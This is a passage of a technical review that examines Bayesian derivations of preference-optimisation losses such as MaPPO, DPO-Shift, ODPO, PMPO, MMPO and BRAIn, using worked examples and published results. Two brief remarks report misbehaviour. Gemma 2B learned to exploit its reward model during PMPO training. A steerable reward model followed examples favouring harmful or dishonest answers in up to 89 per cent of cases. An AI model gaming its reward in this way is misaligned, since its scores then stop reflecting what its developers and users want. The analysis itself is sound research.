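Human labels could disagree with the reward model. If the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, the gap would be negative and the loss would train the policy to make that answer more likely. Lan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the gap lies between 0 and 1.

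### The prior is not a distribution

Lan and colleagues say that their construction keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In the form that leads to their loss, the probability exceeds 1 whenever the rejected answer's reward is positive and the gap is below 1. In the example above, it was 1.17. The printed form exceeds 1 when that reward is negative. This alone would not be a problem, because a density can exceed 1, as the prior $6q(1-q)$ from the first section does when it reaches 1.5.

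The main problem is that the formula's integral over all rewards is infinite. If the rejected answer's reward stays fixed and the preferred answer's grows, the formula approaches 1 rather than 0. If the rejected answer's reward grows instead, the formula increases without limit, and it is already about 5,200 for a preferred reward of 1 and a rejected reward of 10.

Such a reward function contradicts the label by rating the rejected answer nine points higher, so its likelihood is only 0.0001. Multiplying by the prior raises its weight to 0.65, not far below the 0.73 of the reward function that agrees with the label, so the prior has cancelled nearly all the information the label gave about the rejected answer.

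A proper prior would also keep the estimate finite, as the Gaussian did in the first section. Like DPO's loss, MaPPO's keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, so it has no minimum for a freely adjustable policy. Lan and colleagues derive a "stable log-linear relationship" between the two log-probabilities by setting part of the gradient to zero, but a freely adjustable policy cannot satisfy that condition for any positive gap.

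As the formula enters the loss once per comparison, it also behaves like a penalty when data accumulate.

### The leftover normaliser

The last step of the derivation replaces rewards with implicit rewards. This works in DPO because $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between the two rewards. In MaPPO one reward has weight 1 and the other has weight $\Delta$, so

$$r_w - \Delta r_l = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \Delta\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + (1-\Delta)\,\beta\log Z(x).$$

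Lan and colleagues drop the last term without comment by writing the reward as the implicit reward alone. That term is largest for near-ties, the pairs for which they designed the method. In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, if the best answer is preferred, the middle one is rejected and the score gap is 0.04, the left-hand side is 1.96. Without the last term, the right-hand side is only 0.97.

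One can repair this step by applying the prior only to rewards that have the form of an implicit reward, for which $\log Z(x)$ is zero. The paper doesn't state this restriction, but without it, a reward model that gave every answer a reward of 100 would have a loss of almost zero, since $\sigma(100-4)$ is practically 1, even though it had learned no preferences. Implicit rewards can't all be large, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. The loss for the policy therefore makes sense largely because of $\log Z(x)$, the term that its derivation leaves out.

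### Does the choice of prior matter?

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is not unique and that designing a prior relies on domain expertise. They chose this form because it leads to a simple loss, and they warn that other choices would be hard to compute. They argue that changing the reward model has an effect equivalent to changing the prior, and they do not test other priors. Proposition C.1 makes this equivalence precise for priors that affect the loss only through the coefficient of the rejected answer's term.

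In the first part, replacing $\Delta$ with any other function $g$ of the two scores gives, by definition, the MaPPO loss with $g$ as its factor. The second part covers functions of the form $g(a,b)=T(a)-T(b)$. Using such a function is the same as applying $T$ to every score and keeping the original formula. With $T(a)=a^2$, for instance, the printer scores become 0.90 and 0.83, and the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.07.

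The proposition is correct, but it weakens the case for calling the factor a prior, because it shows that a developer can choose any factor and describe it as the result of some prior. It gives no reason to prefer one factor to another. The second part also leaves out the simplest alternative, a constant, because no $T$ satisfies $T(a)-T(b)=0.9$ for all pairs of scores. Testing different reward models therefore can't show whether a constant factor would have worked equally well.

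The scale of the scores is also a free choice. In the tests with different reward models, Lan and colleagues passed the raw rewards through the logistic function to map them to between 0 and 1. If they did the same in the printer example, the raw rewards were about 2.94 and 2.31. A Bradley-Terry reward model determines only the difference between them, 0.63. Adding 2 to both raw rewards would describe the same preferences but shrink the factor from 0.04 to 0.006, and subtracting 2 would raise it to 0.14. The factor therefore depends on an arbitrary constant, even though the method, as Lan and colleagues emphasise, adds no setting that needs tuning.

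They compared four reward models in the iterative setting. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard. Before preference training, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 42.9 and Llama-3-8B had scored 10.2.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MaPPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 46.9 | 61.6 | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 48.3 | 52.0 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
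| Uncertainty-aware | 55.1 | 59.4 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Low quality | 43.5 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 16.1 |

MaPPO helped in all eight cases, and also in all eight on AlpacaEval. The largest gain was 14.7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the standard reward model, and the others ranged from 2.7 to 8.3 points. The low-quality reward model ranked sixth from the bottom on a public leaderboard, but Qwen still gained 4.9 points when trained with its scores.

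Lan and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But the same result would be expected if most of the benefit came from weakening the push against rejected answers, and little from the information in the scores. A badly informed prior normally makes an estimate worse. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the reward model also produced the labels, so the prior and the data both change from row to row.

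### The same loss without a prior

A few months before MaPPO, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a loss of the same form without using Bayes' rule. The loss multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor between 0 and 1. The developer sets this factor, which either stays fixed for the whole run or changes linearly over time.

Their theorem explains why this reduces displacement. Similar answers share much of their text and internal representation, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Yang and colleagues measure this by the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which is positive when lowering one probability also lowers the other. After one training step, the average log-probability of the preferred answers exceeds its value under DPO by $(1-f)$ times a weighted average of these inner products, where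 $f$ is the factor. For Llama 3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs.

By the same theorem, the step also changes a smoothed measure of how often the policy ranks the pair correctly, again in proportion to $1-f$. This change was negative for 81.7 per cent of the pairs. A smaller factor therefore protects the preferred answer more, but the model learns less about the difference between the two answers.

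Their MT-Bench scores reflect this trade-off:

| Factor | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Factors of 0.8 and 0.9 improved Llama, but no fixed factor beat DPO on Qwen, and low factors harmed both. But even a small reduction changed the probabilities a lot. At 0.95, the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of the preferred test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. A factor of 1.05 had the opposite effect, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

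MaPPO can be described as DPO-Shift with a separate factor for every pair. A reasonable defence of the method is that near-ties need a weaker push than clear contrasts, and a reward model can distinguish the two, so the scaling is useful whether or not it is called a prior. It also adds no overhead where a reward model already ranks the answers. Lan and colleagues measured the same training time, scoring time and peak memory with and without it.

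The defence would be stronger if an experiment compared the true gaps with a control that gives every pair the average gap as its factor, or one that shuffles the gaps among the pairs. Any advantage of the true gaps would show how much the reward model's scores contribute. The published comparisons include neither control. In DPO-Shift, a single low factor did badly, which suggests that individual factors may matter, but the two studies used different data and models.

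### Putting the strength of preference into the likelihood

A score gap can also enter the model as part of the observed data. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) starts from a known property of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a labeller perceives each answer's reward with random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and picks the answer that seems better. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so an answer with reward $r_w$ beats one with reward $r_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

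The probability that the first answer seems better by more than a margin $m$ is then $\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$. This gives the loss of DPO with an offset (ODPO):

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - m\right).$$

Both rewards keep a weight of 1, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. This uses no prior, and the probabilities are coherent for positive margins. The probabilities for the two answers add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that neither seems better by more than $m$.

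In their experiments, Amini and colleagues set $m$ to the logarithm of the score difference $d$. The modelled probability then becomes the first expression below, next to MaPPO's for comparison:

$$\text{ODPO: } \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+d\,e^{r_l}} \qquad\qquad \text{MaPPO: } \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+(e^{r_l})^{d}}.$$

For a near-tie with $d=0.04$, ODPO gives the whole pair an initial weight of 0.04, compared with 0.5 in DPO, so the pair has little influence on either answer. MaPPO keeps the full initial push towards the preferred answer and removes most of the push against the other. If the two answers really are almost equally good, ODPO makes more sense as inference, because the policy has little reason to favour one of them. MaPPO makes sense if the aim is to imitate good answers.

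The logarithm in ODPO's margin makes its probabilities incoherent when two scores differ by less than 1, because the margin is then negative. If the scores differ by $d=0.04$ and the rewards are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.96 of "winning", and the two probabilities add up to 1.92. The problem doesn't arise for the human ratings in ODPO's summarisation experiment, which were on a seven-point scale and so differed by at least 1.

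Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on three tasks. For film reviews and toxic text, they trained models at many values of $\beta$ and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the starting model. ODPO produced all of these models when trained on 5,000 pairs of reviews, and two thirds of them with 7,500 pairs. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs of toxic and less toxic text, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. The difference shrank at 10,000 pairs, so the extra information in the scores seems to help most when data are scarce.

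The evidence is weaker on summaries of Reddit posts. ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result clearly differs from 50 per cent.

ODPO's margin still depends on choices made by hand. Amini and colleagues compared the logarithm with two other functions. With the logarithm, the model reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4, compared with a divergence of about 1 for the unscaled difference. They also multiply the margin by a weight, which they set to 1.

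The likelihood itself leaves some information unused. It treats a score difference as a minimum, so the loss continues to fall however far the policy exceeds the margin. If a rater reported the perceived margin exactly, the right likelihood would be the logistic density at that value, and the loss would be

$$-\log\sigma(g-m)-\log\sigma(m-g),$$

where $g$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. This has its minimum at $g=m$, so the estimate is finite without a prior.

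### A prior centred on the reward model's estimate

A reward model could supply a real prior in a similar way. In the printer example, the raw difference of 0.63 corresponds to a 65 per cent chance that the first answer wins. The prior on the reward gap could be a Gaussian with mean 0.63 and standard deviation 1. One win for the first answer, from a labeller whose judgements the reward model had not been trained on, would then raise the MAP estimate of the gap to 0.92, which corresponds to a 71 per cent chance. Thirty wins out of thirty would raise the chance to 93 per cent. This prior is normalisable and doesn't depend on the new label. It contains only the difference between the rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Its standard deviation represents how far the reward model's estimates tend to be wrong, which can be checked against fresh judgements. The prior would not fix the level of the two answers'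 probabilities, because it concerns only their ratio.

Lan and colleagues did test a method that pulls the policy's reward gap towards the reward model's, though without new labels or a stated prior. It is called RPO and comes from Nvidia's Nemotron-4 project. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompts and the same reward model, it scored much lower than MaPPO:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
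| DPO | 32.01 | 45.5 |
| RPO | 32.76 | 46.2 |
| MaPPO | 38.24 | 59.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 33.80 | 46.9 |
| Iterative RPO | 34.82 | 56.7 |
| Iterative MaPPO | 39.10 | 61.6 |

Matching the gap lets both probabilities fall together, whereas MaPPO discourages this when the two answers are nearly tied. If the preferred answer in the running example drops to a fifth of its reference probability, with $\beta=1$, the rejected answer's log-probability has to fall by a further 1.6 nats under DPO to keep the loss the same, and by a further 40 nats under MaPPO with a gap of 0.04.

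## Can a prior be learned from data and still be a prior?

In most of the methods so far, developers either wrote down a prior or took it from an existing model. PIPA's learned class prior is an exception, because a network fits it to the same labels used to train the policy. This seems to break the rule that a prior must not use the labels it will be combined with. But statisticians routinely learn priors from data using empirical Bayes and hierarchical Bayes, both of which work only under certain conditions.

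### Five annotators

Suppose five annotators repeatedly rate how much better answer A is than answer B. Their average ratings are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard error of 1. Annotators differ in taste, so each annotator $j$ has their own true opinion $\theta_j$, which the average rating $x_j$ measures with noise. We assume that the prior for each $\theta_j$ is the same Gaussian, with an unknown mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.

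Empirical Bayes picks the $m$ and $s$ that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_5\mid m,s) = \prod_{j=1}^{5}\int p(x_j\mid\theta_j)\,p(\theta_j\mid m,s)\,d\theta_j.$$

In this example each average rating follows a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2+1$. The five ratings have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the best fit is $m=1$ and $s=1$. The prior is then as precise as one annotator's ratings, so each estimate moves halfway towards the group mean, to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

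The calculation now treats $m=1$ and $s=1$ as known, although five annotators are far too few to establish them. Hierarchical Bayes puts a prior on $m$ and $s$ as well. Take a very wide prior on $m$, and give the values 0, 1 and 2 for $s$ equal probability. After the ratings, these values have probabilities of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.35, so the data hardly settle how much annotators differ. For the annotator with an average of 3, the methods give:

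| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| This annotator's ratings alone | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Empirical Bayes | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 2.0 | 0.95 |

The estimates of the last two methods agree, but empirical Bayes is overconfident. It also uses this annotator's ratings twice, once to fit the prior and once to update it. A prior fitted to the other four annotators would have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the estimate would be 1.0 instead of 2.0. With five hundred annotators, leaving one out would change almost nothing, so the double use would be harmless.

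The method fails when there is only one unknown. In the first section's example of three wins out of three, the prior with the highest marginal likelihood puts all its probability on $q=1$, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate again but with no uncertainty. A learned prior can serve as a prior only if many unknown quantities share it.

ChatGPT users who pick between two answers are a case with enough unknowns. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, user $j$ picks it with probability

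$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right),$$

where the hidden attentiveness $\eta_j$ lies between 0 (random clicking) and 1. Cai and Li fit the distribution of $\eta$ across users by marginal likelihood. For example, suppose $\mu=0.8$ and users are either fully attentive or random. A user who picks the stronger model 8 times out of 10 is attentive with probability 0.87 if half of all users are, but 0.63 if a fifth are.

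The labels alone cannot determine both $\mu$ and $\eta$. As Cai and Li point out, $\mu=0.6$ with full attention and $\mu=1$ with an attentiveness of 0.2 give the same 60 per cent chance. They remove the ambiguity by placing a prior on $\mu$ or estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of expert labels. With $\mu$ known, they prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one as the numbers of users and labels grow.

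This satisfies the working criteria well, but the method then makes a separate choice to discard the labels of users below a chosen attentiveness. Bayes' rule would keep every label and give those users' labels less weight. Since users look attentive partly because they chose the stronger model, the remaining labels are slightly biased towards that model.

### Priors on Bradley-Terry rewards

A prior on rewards has to fix the zero point that the Bradley-Terry model leaves open, and it should do so without favouring any answer in advance.

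Setting one answer's reward to zero achieves only the first aim. If answer C has a reward of zero and A and B have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, the gap between A and C has a standard deviation of 1, but the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 1.41. Under this prior, comparisons with C tend to be closer only because someone chose C as the zero point. Giving all three answers the same independent Gaussian prior avoids this and still fixes the zero point, because adding 100 to every reward would make them all very improbable.

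*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) mentions two standard priors, independent Gaussians and a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. Here it applies to the strengths $e^{r}$ divided by their total. If all its parameters equal $a$, the chance $q$ that one answer beats another has a density proportional to $q^{a-1}(1-q)^{a-1}$, however many other answers there are. For $a=2$ this is the prior $6q(1-q)$ from the first section.

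One could learn $a$ by empirical Bayes, but not from typical preference data. With one label per pair, each answer has an even chance of winning under every value of $a$, so the marginal likelihood is completely flat. Two labels per pair are enough, since they agree with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1}.$$

For $a=2$ this is 60 per cent. In one of the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed 72 per cent of the time, which gives $a=0.64$. A single win then implies a 72 per cent chance of winning again, or a reward gap of 0.94. Cal-DPO's hand-set targets imply a gap of 1, so a learned prior would come close to justifying them for annotators like these.

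This calculation treats each pair's preference probability as a separate unknown. A reward model, however, shares parameters between pairs, so one label per pair can provide some information about the spread of rewards, but only under the assumption that similar texts have similar rewards.

### Expectation-maximisation with good and bad answers

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, treat the answer itself as the hidden quantity. They first released the paper as *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, and their method is called PMPO. The policy produces an answer $y$, which then succeeds with probability $p(S\mid y)$. Training maximises the marginal likelihood of success,

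$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,p(S\mid y).$$

The policy is the prior over answers here, so this is empirical Bayes with a trainable prior. Expectation-maximisation (EM) solves the problem in two alternating steps. The E-step computes the posterior over answers given success, starting from the current model:

$$\hat q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(S\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,p(S\mid y')}.$$

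The M-step fits the policy to $\hat q$ by weighted maximum likelihood. The fitted policy then becomes the reference for the next round.

In the toy case, with the shifted rewards treated as log-probabilities of success, one round gives the same posterior as before: 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A second round multiplies by the same success probabilities and gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. After ten rounds, the best answer has more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. In general, $k$ exact rounds give the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective with the original $\beta$ divided by $k$.

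The first round therefore applies Bayes' rule, but every later round reuses evidence that is already in the prior. Without early stopping, the policy collapses onto the best answer, as the learned prior for a single unknown did above. Abdolmaleki and colleagues update the reference model repeatedly in most of their experiments, including those with language models. This suits their aim of maximising success, but the resulting policy is no longer a posterior.

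Their main addition concerns bad answers. Ordinary EM learns only from successes, so they substitute $p(S\mid y) = 1 - p(\text{bad}\mid y)$ in the E-step. Let $b$ be the share of the reference model's answers that are bad, and $t(y)$ the distribution of those bad answers. The M-step's objective becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim t}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] - \frac{1}{b}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right).$$

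The first term lowers the probability of bad answers, and the second, the KL term, keeps the policy near the reference model. The KL term follows from the algebra, including its direction and its weight of $1/b$, whereas an older version of the derivation added it as a practical constraint. The weight can also be checked, since $b$ is the fraction of answers that fail.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace $1/b$ with one tunable $\beta$ for all prompts, "for simplicity". The consequences follow from maximising the simplified objective, whose optimum is proportional to

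$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\beta - \frac{p(\text{bad}\mid y)}{b}\right)$$

if the bracket is never negative. With $\beta=2$ and answers that are definitely good or bad, the share of bad answers changes as follows:

| Bad answers before training | Weight from the derivation | Bad answers at the optimum with $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 20% | 5 | No optimum exists |

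In the last row, lowering the probability of bad answers improves the objective without limit. With the derived weights, the share of bad answers would be zero in every row.

The replacement matters less in their own experiments. They usually rank four samples and label the top two good and the bottom two bad, so $b$ is one half for every prompt. Their default weight of 2 for learning from bad answers alone then equals the derived weight. For learning equally from good and bad answers, the derivation gives 1, but their default is 0.5. In simulated control tasks, learning from bad answers alone worked only with $\beta$ above 1.

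A robot-stacking experiment shows how useful negative feedback can be. The robot's average reward was 24 when it imitated all the recorded episodes, 26 with an extra term for good actions, 77 with a term for bad actions and 93 with both. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. It learned faster from good and bad answers together than from either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. However, GPT-4's preference for the trained model over the original fell partway through training, because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. This is common in RLHF, but repeated updates on the same reward model's scores would probably make it worse.

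PMPO therefore has a clear generative model and a normalised prior, and its derivation holds up to the step that introduces the KL weight. The success probability remains a design choice, as the paper says. When the top two of four sampled answers count as successes, an answer's success also depends on the other three.

### A marginal likelihood that cancels out

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, apply a similar idea to fixed preference pairs. In their model, the policy produces a hidden answer $z$, and a target text then arises from $z$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(z)}$, where

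$$R(z) = r(z) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z).$$

MMPO maximises the probability of the target summed over all hidden answers. The reference model thus enters through the likelihood, while the policy serves as the prior. MMPO obtains $R$ by dropping the entropy term from the reward-minus-KL objective, so the exact optimum puts all the probability on one answer.

Najafi and Fyshe approximate the sum by keeping only the preferred and the rejected answer. If an answer's score is $s = \log\pi_\theta + R$, the objective is $\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer with weight $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ and that of the rejected answer with weight $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$. They describe this as implicit preference optimisation because the answer with the higher score gets more weight.

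The reward is unknown, so the method uses a hand-set margin in its place and rescales $R$ to between 0 and 1 within each batch. After rescaling, $R$ has little influence, because the log-probabilities of whole answers often differ by tens of nats. If the rejected answer is 10 nats more likely under the policy, it gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the objective trains the model to write the answer that the labeller rejected.

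To strengthen the preference signal, Najafi and Fyshe add a second loss that resembles DPO's, $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$. But $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ equals $e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, so the complete loss is

$$-\log\left(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\right) - \left[s_w - \log\left(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\right)\right] = -s_w.$$

The marginal likelihood and the rejected answer cancel out, leaving $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ minus the rescaled $R$, which contains no trainable parameters. The code printed in the paper also adds the two losses with equal weight, so MMPO as published is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

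This explains the paper's main empirical finding, that MMPO is unusually insensitive to $\beta$. Najafi and Fyshe attribute the insensitivity to the rescaling within batches, but $\beta$ has no effect on the gradient. The table shows each method's highest win rate against its own starting model, averaged over two AI judges and corrected for length. It also shows the method's average accuracy on ten language tests at the point where it reached that win rate.

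| Model | Win rate, MMPO (%) | Win rate, DPO (%) | Accuracy, MMPO (%) | Accuracy, DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.09 | 16.29 | 34.08 | 32.79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.50 | 71.80 | 36.53 | 35.00 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 67.32 | 51.45 | 43.93 | 43.74 |
| Llama 3-8B | 63.37 | 64.53 | 54.77 | 57.40 |

These results are respectable for imitating good answers, and they show how badly DPO can do on very small models, but they are not evidence for the marginal likelihood term. The only test of that term by itself was an ablation on the 360-million-parameter model that removed the added loss. The win rate rose slightly and the peak accuracy fell. Removing the rescaling instead should have changed nothing, but the paper reports a similar small shift, so both differences may be noise.

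### BRAIn

*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prior fixed, and training only approximates the posterior. The prior is the supervised fine-tuned model, and a hidden variable $G$ indicates whether an answer is good. The posterior is the distribution of answers given $G=1$, which is again the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective, with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.

To connect $G$ with comparisons, Pandey and colleagues assume that an answer's Bradley-Terry strength equals its probability of being good. If two answers are good with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the first wins 60 per cent of comparisons under this assumption. Under the interpretation behind PIPA, in which the winner is the only good answer of the two, it wins 86 per cent.

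Their contribution is how they compute the posterior. For each prompt they sample $n$ answers and give each answer two weights. The first is its share of the posterior within the sample, and the second is its share of the policy, both corrected for how the answers were drawn. Training raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to the first weight minus the second.

In the toy case, with $\gamma=1$ and one sample of each answer drawn from the prior, the posterior weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the policy weights all start at one third. Each update is weighted by the posterior weight minus the policy weight, which gives −0.24, −0.09 and 0.33. These differences shrink to zero once the policy equals the posterior, and Pandey and colleagues prove that this is the only minimum of the loss that the updates implicitly minimise.

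DPO is a special case with two samples per prompt, in which the better answer gets a posterior weight of 1 instead of its proper share. For rewards of 2 and 1, the proper weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss has a minimum at a finite gap between the two answers. Rounding the weights to 1 and 0 removes that minimum, so DPO tends to widen the gap without limit. On this view, that tendency is an approximation error, which one can avoid if the reward model's scores are available.

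Pandey and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The table gives each method's win rate against the datasets' reference answers, judged by the reward model used in training and by Mixtral-8x7B, an independent language model.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, Mixtral (%) | Summaries, reward model (%) | Summaries, Mixtral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
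| DPO on human labels | 54.60 | 67.02 | 86.72 | 60.26 |
| DPO on sampled answers | 87.37 | 66.68 | 90.86 | 60.55 |
| BRAIn | 95.40 | 74.36 | 95.21 | 64.74 |

They also removed DPO's restrictions one at a time on the dialogue data. Using the proper posterior weights raised the Mixtral win rate to 69.28 per cent, comparing all 32 samples at once raised it to 73.89, and sampling from an updated policy raised it to 74.36. When they did not subtract the policy weight, the win rate under the training reward model dropped from 95.4 to 58.3 per cent, although the prior, the likelihood and the posterior were the same, so how one computes a posterior can matter as much as where it comes from.

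BRAIn meets the criteria about as well as the reward-minus-KL objective, and has the same weakness in how it sets the strength of the evidence. The experiments set $\gamma=1$, as in plain Bayes, but they also average log-probabilities over tokens. If the averaging applies to all the log-probabilities in the weights, a 50-token answer has an effective $\beta$ of 0.02.

### A reward model that infers the criterion

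Hong and colleagues come closest to a hierarchical model. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons as input along with the new pair to be scored, so that a user can change the criterion it scores by without retraining. The examples share a hidden criterion, such as harmlessness, and the unknown $z$ is the probability that the first answer in the new pair wins under that criterion. The label is a single draw that favours the first answer with probability $z$.

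A full hierarchical treatment would put a prior on the criterion, update it on the examples and derive a prior for $z$. Hong and colleagues call this prior intractable and replace it with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, regardless of the examples. A network then directly outputs an approximate posterior, a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$. The mean is the usual logistic function of the difference between two scores. The concentration is meant to express the amount of evidence.

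Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

where $q$ is the network's Beta distribution and $N$ the number of examples. With a weight of 1 on the KL term, this would be exact Bayesian inference under the uniform prior, and one observed win would give a mean of 2/3.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for one label has a unique minimum, at

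$$\tau = 2+\frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}.$$

This is the posterior after $N/\lambda$ wins in a row. With eight examples and $\lambda=0.1$, the value they selected, the loss counts one label 80 times and the posterior mean is 0.988. The posterior is proper but overconfident, like a Gibbs posterior with a large weight on the loss.

The same calculation undermines the interpretation of $\tau$. If the first answer wins with probability $p$ in a given context, the mean at the minimum is $(1+pN/\lambda)/(2+N/\lambda)$, but $\tau$ is still $2+N/\lambda$. At the optimum, $\tau$ therefore only reproduces the schedule that the researchers chose, and eight consistent examples should produce the same concentration as eight contradictory ones.

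The penalty helps in practice. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the examples and measured the error as the difference between that fraction and the rate at which the model followed the reversed standard. The table shows the average error on safety comparisons.

| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
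| No KL term | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| KL weight $\lambda/N$ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The uniform prior accounts for most of the improvement, and the schedule helps only with many examples. But the measure is questionable. If 70 per cent of the examples follow the reversed standard, a model would be right most often by applying that standard to every new pair, yet the measure would count this as an error of 0.3.

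On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2 per cent without examples, so the advantage is flexibility rather than accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them in up to 89 per cent of cases.

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiply an answer's score by its confidence, a step they call heuristic. This makes the reward depend on the arbitrary zero point again. An answer with a score of 1 and a confidence of 2 gets a reward of 2, while an answer with a score of 1.5 and a confidence of 1 gets 1.5. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, but the rewards become −2 and −0.5, so the second answer now has the higher reward. A model trained on this reward nevertheless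 solved 53.8 per cent of the 500 problems in a mathematics test, compared with 51.4 per cent for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4 per cent for checking the final answer. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

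## Does a probabilistic derivation justify a loss?

MaPPO trained good models even though its prior is not a distribution, so a loss can work when its derivation fails. DPO raises the opposite doubt because it can be derived in so many ways. Besides the original derivation, it follows from a KL penalty applied only on the dataset, and from the problem of guessing which of two shuffled answers is the good one. Three other derivations give the same formula, and their assumptions have little in common.

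### Three more routes to DPO

The shortest route treats each pair as a classification problem, as Asadi and colleagues do. Give each answer the score $s(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ and turn the two scores into probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{s(y_w)}}{e^{s(y_w)}+e^{s(y_l)}} = \sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big).$$

With a hard label, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the usual classification loss is the DPO loss. Soft labels of 10/11 and 1/11 give the version of DPO with label noise, and a squared error around a fixed gap gives IPO. This derivation needs no reward, labeller or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain why the score should take this form.

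In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf derive DPO from a Gaussian. Let $u_\theta$ be the rejected answer's probability divided by the preferred answer's under the policy, and $u_{\text{ref}}$ the same ratio under the reference model. Raise both to the power $\beta/2$, and treat the results as two draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and an unknown variance $\gamma$, estimated separately for each pair. The negative log-density is

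$$\frac{u_\theta^{\beta}+u_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}{2\gamma}+\log\gamma+\text{constant}.$$

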